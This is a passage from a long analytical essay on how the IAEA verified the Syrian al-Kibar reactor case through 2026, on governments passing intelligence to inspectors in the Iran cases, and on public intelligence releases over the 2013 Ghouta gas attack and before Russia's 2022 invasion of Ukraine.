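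Syria told the agency that "the only explanation" for the uranium was that Israel's missiles had contained it, according to the agency's first report on the case (IAEA 2008). Some munitions do contain uranium, but it is depleted uranium, the dense metal left after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235. A laboratory can tell depleted from natural uranium by measuring the remaining uranium-235, and a senior UN official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had found "not one single depleted uranium particle". The Washington Institute added that no country was known to have put natural uranium in a bomb or missile. A graphite reactor of the kind the Americans had described, however, runs on natural uranium.

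To test Syria's claim that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, the agency asked Syria for supporting information and received none. Israel rejected the claim in a letter of 24 December 2008, saying that it "could not have been the source", according to the news story *U.N. report* (2009). The agency also asked Israel what the munitions had contained, but six months later Israel had not answered, the IAEA (2009) reported. Israel had not yet admitted the raid, which may be why it would not describe the bombs. The agency concluded that there was a "low probability" that the missiles had brought the uranium.

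The particles showed that processed uranium had been at the site, but not that the building was a reactor. In November 2008, ElBaradei warned against rushing to conclude that it was. According to American information, no nuclear material had gone into the reactor before the raid, so the particles must have come from something else. Equipment or clothing brought from a uranium workshop could have carried them.

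The agency had other evidence that did not depend on Syria's cooperation. It studied commercial satellite images taken before the raid and judged that the building's size and layout were similar to those of a reactor. It also noted the pumping station on the Euphrates, which had survived the bombing.

### Three years of refusals

From May 2008 Syria maintained that the building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose. The IAEA (2009) reported that in June and July 2009 it asked to see the debris, the remains of the munitions and any equipment Syria had salvaged. It also wanted to visit three other places it had been told were connected with al-Kibar. Syria replied that it owed no more information because all four sites were military and non-nuclear. This was circular, since the inspectors were trying to find out whether the sites were non-nuclear.

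Syria's credibility suffered again when IAEA inspectors found uranium traces at a small research reactor in Damascus. Syria's explanation did not fit the agency's analysis, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Disputes Syrian Uranium Claims* noted that this was the second time one of its explanations had failed to do so.

The Institute for Science and International Security, which had identified the al-Kibar building on commercial satellite images in October 2007, published an image of one of the three related sites in December 2010 and an image of a suspected uranium conversion plant in February 2011. Conversion turns uranium from ore into the chemical forms a fuel factory needs. In 2026 the IAEA classed one of the three related locations as a uranium conversion site, so the institute appears to have been looking for the right kind of facility. But satellite images could only show inspectors where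 to look, and Syria would not let them in.

### "Very likely" a reactor

In May 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. He relied partly on information from other governments, so the finding was not wholly independent of the American case. But the agency had also taken its own samples, analyzed the images itself, and tested Syria's explanation and found it improbable. Amano could not reach a judgment on the three related locations.

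The Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency's work, responded on 9 June. It found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and by failing to hand over the design. This finding did not depend on the reactor's purpose. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* lists the Board's complaints, including that Syria had supplied no documents to support its story and had refused to engage seriously since the June 2008 visit.

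The Board adopted the resolution by a vote rather than by consensus. The UN secretary-general forwarded it to the Security Council a week later, and the Council imposed no penalty on Syria. In February 2012, as civil war spread, Syria cited the security situation and told the agency it would send a detailed response later. More than eleven years later it had not sent one, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024).

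### Israel's admission and a second set of samples

Israel publicly acknowledged the raid on 21 March 2018, in a statement by its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Few people had doubted that Israel bombed al-Kibar. The statement was weak evidence about what had been inside, because Israel had an obvious interest in saying that it had destroyed a reactor.

The next real evidence came from the three related locations. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA since 2019, met President Bashar al-Assad in Damascus in March 2024 and persuaded him to reopen the matter. Inspectors took samples at two of the locations in June and at the third in October. Rebels overthrew Assad in December, before Syria had seen the results.

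Grossi gave them to the government of the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, on 4 June 2025. At one of the three places, laboratories had found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel. The government told the IAEA it had no information that could explain the particles, and it let inspectors return the next day for more samples. The IAEA announced that al-Sharaa had granted "immediate and unrestricted access" to the sites it wanted to see.

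Press accounts often give the wrong location for these samples. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) places the sampling at al-Kibar, but the IAEA reported in September 2025 that the samples came from the related locations. In June 2025, Grossi was still asking to return to al-Kibar. The location matters because the missiles that hit al-Kibar could not explain uranium found elsewhere. The particles suggested that Syria had been preparing fuel, and the agency now had to find out where that fuel was.

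### The site Syria declared in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site and invited inspectors to verify it and any nuclear material there. Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, said in a joint statement with Grossi that his government had acted on its own initiative, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government may also have guessed that others already knew about the site. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reported that the United States and Israel had been watching a place called "Site 99" for two years, and that Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material from the al-Kibar project there.

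Early descriptions of the material were wrong or vague. American officials told Axios on 10 August that it was yellowcake, a powder refined from uranium ore. Grossi visited the site on 18 August and spoke of "a few tons of nuclear material that could be put to bad use". On 1 September the agency sent its member states a confidential report, seen by several news agencies, that gave the amount as about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal.

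About 55 tonnes of this was fuel rods with cladding, the metal skin that seals in the uranium. The Turkish newspaper Dünya, in *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, gives the number of rods as 8,808. The other 18 tonnes were scrap and waste. These finds are much stronger evidence than yellowcake would have been, because countries without reactors also produce and sell yellowcake, while clad rods of natural uranium metal have hardly any use except in a reactor designed for them. The scrap and waste suggest that Syria made the rods itself, since a fuel factory produces both. The inspectors put all of the material under containment and surveillance, which usually means seals and cameras.

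At al-Kibar, Syrian crews were digging up what Assad's government had buried. Inspectors visited on 29 August, and the agency confirmed that the exposed cooling works were "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Cooling pipes alone would be modest evidence, since other kinds of plant need them too, but Grossi's team had also visited a store holding large quantities of graphite. Counting the rods, inspectors had now seen the fuel, the moderator and part of the cooling system of the type of reactor the Americans had described in 2008.

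The agency also told its members that it thought one of the three related locations had been for uranium conversion, fuel fabrication or both, and another for storing construction material. It thought the third had been for storing material on its way to or from al-Kibar and for "planned reprocessing activities". The Americans had found no reprocessing plant in 2008. Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that inspectors visited two other locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, though they were still waiting for the laboratory results.

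Journalists who saw the report differed on how far the agency had moved from its 2011 judgment. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* said that the agency had confirmed its view that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Zappei quoted a firmer passage, in which the agency said it could establish that Syria had failed to report nuclear facilities, including "a nuclear reactor under construction". The agency may have used both phrases, repeating the old one when it described its earlier finding, but for practical purposes it now treated the reactor as a fact.

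The fuel and the graphite were now evidence against the view of Yousry Abushady, the IAEA inspector who had rejected the American claim in 2008. The agency also confirmed its earlier assessment that the reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated.

### The Board closes the case

On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the 2011 finding by adopting a resolution that Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia put forward. This time no state objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). Syria will now have the same routine inspections as other countries without nuclear weapons.

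The Board closed the legal case before the inspectors had finished their work. It encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to report what the excavation uncovered. Sonia Farrey, speaking for Britain, congratulated Syria but said the origin of the material still needed explaining. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the European Union asked Syria to bring in an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access than the standard one.

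### Why it took a new government

The IAEA starts from what a state declares. If it suspects a state has left something out, it can demand a special inspection, but it cannot force its way in. The Institute for Science and International Security called for a special inspection in Syria in 2010 and again in February 2011. The agency never formally demanded one, and after 2011 it depended on the Security Council, which did not act.

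Assad had little to gain from telling the truth, because handing over the rods would have been a confession. Al-Sharaa's government could make the same disclosure and blame Assad. In return, the Board declared Syria compliant, the uranium stayed in Syria under inspection, and Grossi discussed nuclear power with al-Sharaa. Al-Shibani suggested that Syria might use the uranium in a peaceful programme.

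The IAEA made some progress while Assad was still in power, because in 2024 he allowed the sampling that produced the first sign of a fuel supply. But he allowed only swabs at places that Syria had had years to clean up. The rods were at a site unknown to the IAEA. The reactor's foundations were buried, and only the Syrian government could order an excavation.

If Assad had stayed in power, the public evidence would probably still have been limited to the IAEA's "very likely" assessment, some uranium particles and Syria's denial. That would have been a poor result for a true claim that the Americans had held with high confidence since 2007. Iraq's files also opened only after its government fell, but inspectors had already tested the main nuclear claims there because they had access to the country and the objects in question still existed.

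### The claims of 2008 against the findings of 2026

| What the Americans said in April 2008 | What the IAEA had found by September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | Cooling works consistent with a reactor, and fuel for one | Confirmed |
| It was gas-cooled and used graphite | The agency confirmed this type, and inspectors saw a large store of graphite | Confirmed |
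| It was weeks or months from operating | Grossi called it nearly complete, and the rods existed | Largely confirmed, though the exact timing is unknown |
| They could not say where the fuel was | 55 tonnes of rods at a site near Damascus, and a fuel plant in Syria | Answered 18 years late, except for where the uranium first came from |
| They knew of no reprocessing plant nearby | A location for planned reprocessing | Partly answered, since a plan is not a plant |
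| North Korea helped to build it | No new public evidence | Open |
| The plutonium was for weapons | A type of reactor well suited to making it | Open |

The number of rods also bears on the argument between Jeffrey Lewis, who thought the reactor's core was much smaller than Yongbyon's, and Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director. Yongbyon's core holds about 8,000 rods containing some 50 tonnes of uranium. Syria had slightly more of both, which supports Hayden's side but doesn't settle the matter, because some of the rods may have been spares or a second load for a smaller core.

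By the same arithmetic, a Syrian rod contained a little over six kilograms of uranium on average, almost exactly as much as a Yongbyon rod. That is what one would expect if the Syrians had copied the North Korean design, but it is only a weak hint that North Koreans helped them. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*, a history that relies partly on private information, says that Syrian technicians died in an explosion in North Korea in the years before the raid. This suggests contact between the two countries but does not prove that they built the reactor together. Amano reported in 2011 that the agency had information suggesting North Korean help, but that information came from other governments. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Grossi has no mandate to investigate the question further. Syrian documents and people who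 worked on the project could now answer it, if the new government makes them available.

On 7 September, Grossi described the reactor as "very efficient" at producing material that a state could use directly in nuclear weapons, as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. According to *Ο ΔΟΑΕ έκλεισε τον συριακό φάκελο*, from the Greek news site Insider.gr, he declined to say whether the programme had a military aim when reporters asked, and said only that Syrian officials of the time "didn't want the world to know what they were doing". He had gone further the year before, when he told the Associated Press that the agency judged some of Syria's activities to be "probably related to nuclear weapons" (repeated in Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*).

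The case for a weapons purpose is stronger than it was in 2008. Inspectors have since identified a fuel plant and a site where Syria planned to reprocess spent fuel, the kind of supporting facilities the Americans had been unable to find. Syria had no nuclear power stations, so it would have had little civilian reason to separate plutonium. But inspectors have reported no work on a bomb itself, and no order or document giving the purpose of the plutonium.

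## Giving intelligence to inspectors instead of the public

A government that finds evidence of a secret weapons programme can give it in confidence to an inspectorate instead of publishing it. The inspectorate checks the evidence and announces only its conclusions. Governments had been passing intelligence on other countries to the IAEA since the early 1990s, but the United States told the agency about al-Kibar only on the day it told the public.

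### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson explain that a government faces a dilemma over exposing a violation only if it has something to gain and also expects exposure to do harm. The gain, such as sanctions on a rival, is what they call an incrimination benefit. The harm, which they call an adaptation cost, comes from others changing their behaviour once they know what the government knows. If a state learns that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but can't afford to move the plant underground, publishing the pictures does little harm. If the violator is a friend, the government may have no wish to expose it.

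When both conditions hold, governments often keep quiet. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give the example of Pakistan in 1978, when American officials had clear signs that it had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. The officials withheld what they knew, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop Pakistan. The draft also describes the CIA's reaction to the release of the Cuban photographs of 1962. In a memo of March 1963, the agency complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

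In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. The pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the graves and scattered the evidence.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can make sharing intelligence less risky if it has a confidentiality system, which sorts documents by sensitivity, limits who may read them, stores them securely and punishes staff who leak. Its experts can then test details that the public never sees, and governments will accept their conclusion if they think the experts are competent and unbiased. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such a system. The United States at first refused to give it intelligence that linked leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal promised to protect such material, the Americans handed over evidence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević,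 the Yugoslav president.

### Does secrecy bring in more intelligence?

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested the idea on the IAEA, using new data on the intelligence that governments had disclosed to the agency and analysing every known case of nuclear proliferation. It concluded that governments shared more intelligence because the agency had become better at protecting secrets, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterwards. An earlier abstract of the article (Carnegie and Carson, 2017) describes the change at the agency as a series of reforms.

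The first result is easier to accept than the second. If officials fear leaks, better protection should make them more willing to share. But the IAEA changed in other ways in the same period. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, explains that the agency began to accept members' intelligence about one another in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. That shock probably made governments more willing to share, however well the agency protected their intelligence. A fall in suspected facilities could also mean that fewer states wanted a bomb, or that cheating states hid their facilities better.

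The available records also limit the article. Its replication data draw on the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, the American national archives and two research archives. Scholars can't count disclosures that left no trace in such places, and the most closely guarded disclosures are probably the least likely to appear there.

Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some way of handling confidential information, so the IAEA is not a special case. Their sample was 106 organisations, according to the review.

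They also warn that the arrangement gives power to governments that have intelligence to share, because they can "turn the spigot" on or off and so influence whom the inspectors investigate. The United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, and according to the review this led the agency to look harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency therefore has no general right to search for undeclared work there. But the warning doesn't depend on that comparison, since inspectors can't follow up tips they never receive.

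### When publicity weakens a treaty

In a separate article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing states that break international agreements sometimes weakens the rules, although most scholars of these agreements assume that it strengthens them. If states learn that cheating is common, they expect less disgrace for cheating themselves. Studies of drinking and tax evasion have found something similar among individuals. A state that learns that its neighbour is building a bomb may also start to build one out of fear.

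The model has three players: an enforcer, a state that may cheat, and a third state that can't see whether the other has cheated. If cheating occurs, the enforcer finds out and must decide whether to reveal it. Once exposed, the cheating state can stop and be forgiven or continue and be punished. The enforcer's means of punishment may be strong or weak. The third state learns of the cheating only if the enforcer reveals it. It then decides whether to follow the rules itself.

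The model predicts that the enforcer will hide a violation when it can't reverse it and others are likely to copy it, and will otherwise publish it. An early version, Carnegie and Carson (2014), in *Spotlight*, listed 13 countries to test, all with secret programmes that American intelligence had detected. Using declassified documents, Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders generally behaved as predicted. A government might also hide an ally's cheating because it needs the ally, and the two motives can be hard to tell apart in an old memo. Kaplow (2014) makes a related argument, that news of states keeping an agreement encourages others to comply, while news of violations can discourage them.

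The argument matters for preventive action because a release meant to justify force is supposed to frighten other countries, and the fear that wins support for a strike may also give the target's neighbours a reason to arm. But Carnegie and Carson accept that if enforcers often hide violations, states will stop trusting that anyone is enforcing the rules.

### From a tip to a sample

Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, explains that a government which gives the IAEA photographs of another country's secret site will degrade them first to protect its methods, which makes them harder to authenticate. If the agency doubts something in a public database, it can ask the people who run the database, but an intelligence service may not answer its questions.

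The staff then compare the material with what they already have, such as the state's declarations, earlier inspection results, satellite images and reports from other governments. They look for agreement between sources that could not have copied one another. Such agreement can show that a document is plausible, but a well-informed forger would also match the known facts.

The agency then questions the accused state and asks to visit sites. In 2008 it wanted Iran to explain several matters, including how Iran had acquired a document about uranium metal. On 2 April it also asked to see places connected with making centrifuges, enrichment research, and mining and milling uranium (IAEA 2008). Iran had not agreed by 26 May, and in September the IAEA was still asking for information and access.

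If inspectors get in, they can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which look for particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency collected 405 such environmental samples around the world in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*. A sample can confirm a secret tip with evidence that doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever gave it. The agency can then publish the result without mentioning the source of the tip.

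The weakness of this approach, as in Syria, is that inspectors may not get access. According to the Carnegie Endowment, several governments had briefed the agency since the early 1990s about possible undeclared work in Iran. In 2002 the United States reportedly did so nearly three months before the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference about Iran's secret sites. Intensive inspections began only after the public revelations. The private briefings may have helped inspectors know where to look, but it took publicity to put enough pressure on Iran to grant access.

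### The "alleged studies"

In the mid-2000s the IAEA obtained files that appeared to describe Iranian research on high explosives and on fitting a new payload, probably a nuclear one, into a missile's nose cone. The agency called the work the "alleged studies". Iran said it had never had a nuclear weapons programme and that the documents were forged.

Nobody outside a few governments knew for certain where the files came from. American officials first said they came from the laptop of an Iranian who had worked on the project. Common Dreams (2009), in an article critical of the case against Iran, reported that this account later changed. In the newer version, the wife of an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had smuggled the files out on electronic media.

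The IAEA thought the files were credible because they appeared to come "from multiple sources over different periods of time" and were detailed and generally consistent. In February 2008 Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, showed member states a chart, based on the files, of how the supposed weapons project was organised.

Iran couldn't examine much of this evidence properly. In one *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, he told the Board that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized" to give Iran copies. Iran asked for the originals, or at least copies. In another statement to the Board, ElBaradei called on the governments that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. He also told Iran to say which parts were accurate and which, if any, were fabricated or taken from innocent work.

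Both requests were reasonable, and each side could use the other's refusal as an excuse. Iran could say that it couldn't answer documents it wasn't allowed to study, and the agency could reply that Iran surely knew which of the people and workshops named in them were real. The agency also complained that Iran attacked the documents' style and format rather than their substance. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) rejects that complaint.

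In 2009 ElBaradei resisted American and European pressure to publish the allegations in full. His successor, Amano, published them in November 2011 as a 14-page annex. Inter Press Service reported that the annex cited material from ten member states and a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme, and that it described work relevant to a nuclear explosive from the late 1990s until 2003. The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to do such work before the end of 2003 and had done some more afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

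That conclusion makes it unlikely that the whole file was invented, but it doesn't show that every document in it was genuine, because the agency also had other evidence, including its own interviews and inspections.

### The archive from Tehran

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a ton of files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, presented some of them on television that April, and Israel gave material to the IAEA. In September he accused Iran, in a speech at the United Nations, of keeping nuclear equipment and material at another warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district.

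By then little was left at the site. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says that Iran emptied it over the summer, after Israel had revealed that it had the archive. The FDD (2019) also criticises the IAEA for acting slowly. If Israel already knew about the warehouse in April, it could have told the inspectors before presenting the archive on television, while there was still something to find.

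Inspectors visited and took samples, and in November 2019 the IAEA reported finding particles of processed natural uranium at a site Iran had not declared. Iran had removed the large objects but left traces behind, as Syria had at al-Kibar. The particles were much stronger evidence than anything in Netanyahu's presentation because they did not depend on Israel's claims.

Israeli agents took only part of the archive, and Israel had an interest in choosing what the world saw. In a longer study, the FDD urged the IAEA to make Iran hand over the documents the agents had left behind. This would also have given Iran a chance to show that those documents supported a more favorable reading of the seized ones.

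The dispute over Iran's undeclared uranium lasted for years. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs 2020) described how rivalry between Russia and the United States was worsening the IAEA Board's disagreements about Iran. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had failed to explain material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Giving a tip to inspectors therefore doesn't keep it out of the politics of preventive action, and a confirmed finding may be more useful than the original accusation to a government that wants to attack.

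### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few countries can collect intelligence on a well-hidden nuclear site. Carnegie and Carson's draft describes the United States as the leader in this kind of collection and also names Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France and Israel. When inspectors rely on intelligence from these countries, the IAEA's other members cannot be sure whose priorities the inspectors are following.

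Russia raised this openly. Its diplomats called the agency's "information-driven safeguards" "intelligence-driven", and they worried that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that the West wanted to use such safeguards to enter "the national security domain" of developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) estimated that perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, would not endorse the agency's plans. At the general conference that September, many more states joined a resolution asking Amano to explain them.

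The main reply, in Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), is that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectorates are better at confirming or disproving them, because other countries regard inspectorates as legitimate and will let them in. Neither can do the other's job. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence is controversial and risky for both, but thinks it essential to verifying arms control agreements, which generally permit it.

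I think giving intelligence to inspectors protects against false accusations better than selective ones. A government that supplies intelligence can decide where inspectors look but not what a laboratory finds. It can still leave out violations it prefers not to mention, as the United States did with Pakistan's. It would help if more governments shared what they knew and if the agency did more of its own searching of commercial satellite images and trade records.

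Intelligence from many suppliers can also look more independent than it is. The 2011 annex drew on ten states, but *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (Porter, 2011) repeats a Jerusalem Post report that Israeli agencies had supplied critical information for it. Porter also quotes David Albright as saying that, by Heinonen's own account, a document from one member state had convinced Heinonen that the alleged studies were genuine. Albright thought the state was probably Israel. If several governments had received the same report from one service, their agreement would add very little evidence.

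### Planted material

The inspectors caught the Niger forgeries by comparing them with genuine letters, which is harder when the supplier has degraded a document or provided only an electronic copy.

One disputed paper was a two-page text in Farsi that described a four-year programme to make a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, said ElBaradei found it unconvincing. It had no official markings, no identifiable source and no record of who had held it since it was written (Kelley's account is in Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, 2014).

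Another was a graph of the energy released by a nuclear explosion, which officials from a country critical of Iran leaked to the Associated Press in 2012. Common Dreams (2012) argued that someone had adapted it from a graph on the internet. A senior diplomat replied that the IAEA also had a spreadsheet whose data gave the same result, 50 kilotons. The physicist Yousaf Butt answered that this didn't make the graph any more credible, and he was right, since one person could have made both.

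Hibbs thought that the agency had probably seen the graph before the leak and that its staff had argued about whether it was genuine. Amano refused to discuss it, which kept a promise to the supplier but left outsiders unable to tell whether the agency had believed the graph. The leak did some of the damage that Russia feared, because a government used the document in public after apparently failing to persuade with it in private. Hibbs concluded that the agency's credibility depends on careful vetting and, in the end, on the judgement of its director general.

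### The accused state's right to answer

Iran did have some opportunity to respond. In September 2008 it sent written comments on ElBaradei's latest report, and the IAEA circulated them to all members at Iran's request. Before the 2011 annex appeared, Iran invited the head of safeguards to come and "remove ambiguities, if any". Amano replied that he was prepared to send him to discuss the issues in the forthcoming report (IAEA, 2011), but neither exchange gave Iran the documents.

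Suppliers have good reasons to refuse to let the accused state have copies. A copy can show which office a file came from and who had access to it, and an Iranian suspected of passing it on could be executed. But without copies, a falsely accused state could not point out errors like the wrong letterhead and impossible date that exposed the Niger letters as forgeries.

The Yugoslav tribunal handled intelligence partly by holding more hearings in closed session and partly by using it as "lead evidence". Prosecutors used a secret report to find a witness or a grave, then built their case on what they had found. The IAEA did much the same at Turquzabad, where Iran had to explain uranium found there rather than an Israeli document. Inspectors can less easily do this when the allegation concerns a calculation or an organisation chart, which may leave only paper behind. Most of the alleged studies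 were of that kind, so the argument over the documents went on for years.

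## Public releases after 2008: Syria 2013, Ukraine 2022, Iran 2026

Inspectors need time and the accused state's cooperation, so governments that wanted quick support kept publishing intelligence themselves after 2008. American and British officials did so in August 2013, when they blamed Syria's government for a gas attack, and again in the winter of 2021–22, when they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. In February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, partly to prevent dangers that had not yet developed, but published very little of the intelligence behind its claims.

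### The gas attack on Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying nerve agent landed in the rebel-held Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta. President Barack Obama considered limited air strikes to punish the Syrian government and deter it from using such weapons again. His officials had to show who had fired the rockets but, unlike Powell, did not have to predict anything.

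Much of the evidence that an attack had happened was already public. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons on August 21, 2013* cited a hundred videos, thousands of social media posts from at least 12 places, and an aid organisation's report that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve poisoning in under three hours. Anyone could watch the videos, and doctors could judge the symptoms for themselves.

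Most of the evidence about who was responsible was secret, and officials described it without showing it. They said satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports appeared online. They also said that chemical weapons staff had spent three days near a site where the government mixed sarin, a nerve agent, and that the United States had intercepted communications involving a senior official who confirmed the attack and worried about what UN inspectors would find. Officials released a map, but they did not release the launch data or quote the intercept. Reagan had at least given the dates of the Libyan messages in 1986. The 2013 summary probably revealed less to Syria about how the United States intercepted its communications, but it also left everyone else with less evidence to check.

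The drafting was more disciplined than in 2003. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013), an official said that every American intelligence agency had taken part and that they could trace each sentence to their classified analysis. The officials admitted that they had no physiological samples, such as blood, from victims of the 21 August attack. Such samples had been critical to their earlier finding that Syria had used sarin on a small scale.

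The British published their assessment a day before the Americans did. It was a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, from Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government. Day (2013), in *Syria: Reported Chemical Weapons Use*, called it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Syria claimed that the attack was fake or the work of the rebels. The committee asked outside experts whether either was possible, and concluded that the rebels could not have carried out an attack on this scale. The Americans added that they had never seen the rebels mount a large, coordinated rocket attack.

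The two allies differed on the death toll and the motive. The Americans counted 1,429 dead and the British "at least 350". These figures don't strictly contradict each other, but neither government published enough about its method for outsiders to tell which was closer to the true number. The Americans suggested that the Syrian government attacked out of frustration at failing to clear rebels from the suburbs. Day's committee saw "no obvious political or military trigger" for a larger attack, particularly while UN inspectors were in Syria. It said publicly that it had high confidence in all its judgments except the one about motive.

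Critics immediately questioned the motive. The Independent's *Beyond reasonable doubt?* asked why Damascus would use gas while inspectors were in a hotel a dozen miles away and its army was advancing with conventional weapons. The question was fair, but an unexplained motive is weak evidence of innocence when there is good evidence of where the rockets came from. The governments had kept that evidence secret, however, so the public could not examine it.

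### The vote in the House of Commons

Parliament debated the matter on 29 August, the date on Day's letter, so MPs had very little time to study the British assessment. They voted a day before the American one came out.

Both sides invoked Iraq. Cameron told MPs that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned" by it, according to HuffPost UK, and admitted that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible. He argued that Syria was different because nobody was searching for weapons this time. Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013) records him saying that the evidence is "right in front of our eyes", and that even Iran's president accepted that an attack had taken place. These were strong arguments that someone had used gas, but few people disputed that. Ed Miliband, the leader of the opposition, said that one of the most important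 lessons of Iraq was respect for the United Nations, according to Channel 4 News (2013).

In *Foreign Affairs*, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis (2013) asked Cameron to let Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examine the secret evidence. Its members had the clearance to read it, and because some supported intervention and others opposed it, their verdict would have carried more weight with doubters than the prime minister's assurance.

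MPs rejected the opposition's amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Cameron had already said that the UN investigators must finish their work and Parliament must vote again before Britain used force, so MPs were refusing to support even a conditional step. This suggests that better evidence alone might not have saved the motion. But the margin was only 13 votes, so the memory of Iraq could easily have made the difference.

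The UN team published its findings on 16 September, 26 days after the attack, and confirmed that someone had used sarin. Rice (2013), Obama's national security adviser, said in *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN’s Report* that the team had collected rockets and dozens of samples, and that the report added to the evidence against the Syrian government. The team was asked to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them. But its evidence that rockets had delivered the gas supported the American account, because the Americans said that only the government fired rockets on that scale. By then the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Obama had put the strikes aside.

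### Warnings of the invasion of Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

For about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, US and British officials published intelligence on its preparations. They released satellite pictures of troops near the border and described Russian plans to stage a pretext, target Ukrainian dissidents and install compliant leaders in Kyiv. According to experts cited in Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency*, no government had ever disclosed intelligence so extensively or so close to real time.

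NDU Press (2023) quotes an unnamed American official who said in December 2021 that Russia was planning an offensive "as soon as early 2022". The official expected it to involve about 175,000 personnel and 100 battalion tactical groups, the Russian army's basic fighting units. Others could check this forecast over the following weeks because commercial satellites photographed the border area. By mid-February the Americans counted more than 150,000 troops there.

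The troops showed what Russia could do but not what it intended. On 17 February the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke to the Security Council about both. He gave a spoken account, without the recordings and slides that Powell had used. In Rev's *Sec of State Antony Blinken Addresses Russia-Ukraine Crisis UN Speech Transcript* (2022), he predicts an attack "in the coming days" and describes the likely sequence. Russia would invent a pretext, perhaps a fake terrorist attack or mass grave, and might call it genocide. Its leaders might hold theatrical emergency meetings. Missiles and bombs would then fall across Ukraine, cyber attacks would shut down key institutions, and tanks would advance on targets that probably included Kyiv.

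Blinken acknowledged that some people doubted his information because earlier intelligence had not been borne out, and said, "I am here today not to start a war, but to prevent one." He didn't mention Powell by name, but Local 10's *UN council backs talk but no Russia pledge against invasion* (2022) took the remark as a reference to the 2003 speech. The difference mattered because Blinken was asking Russia to withdraw, not asking the Council to support an invasion as Powell had, so the main consequence of being wrong would be embarrassment.

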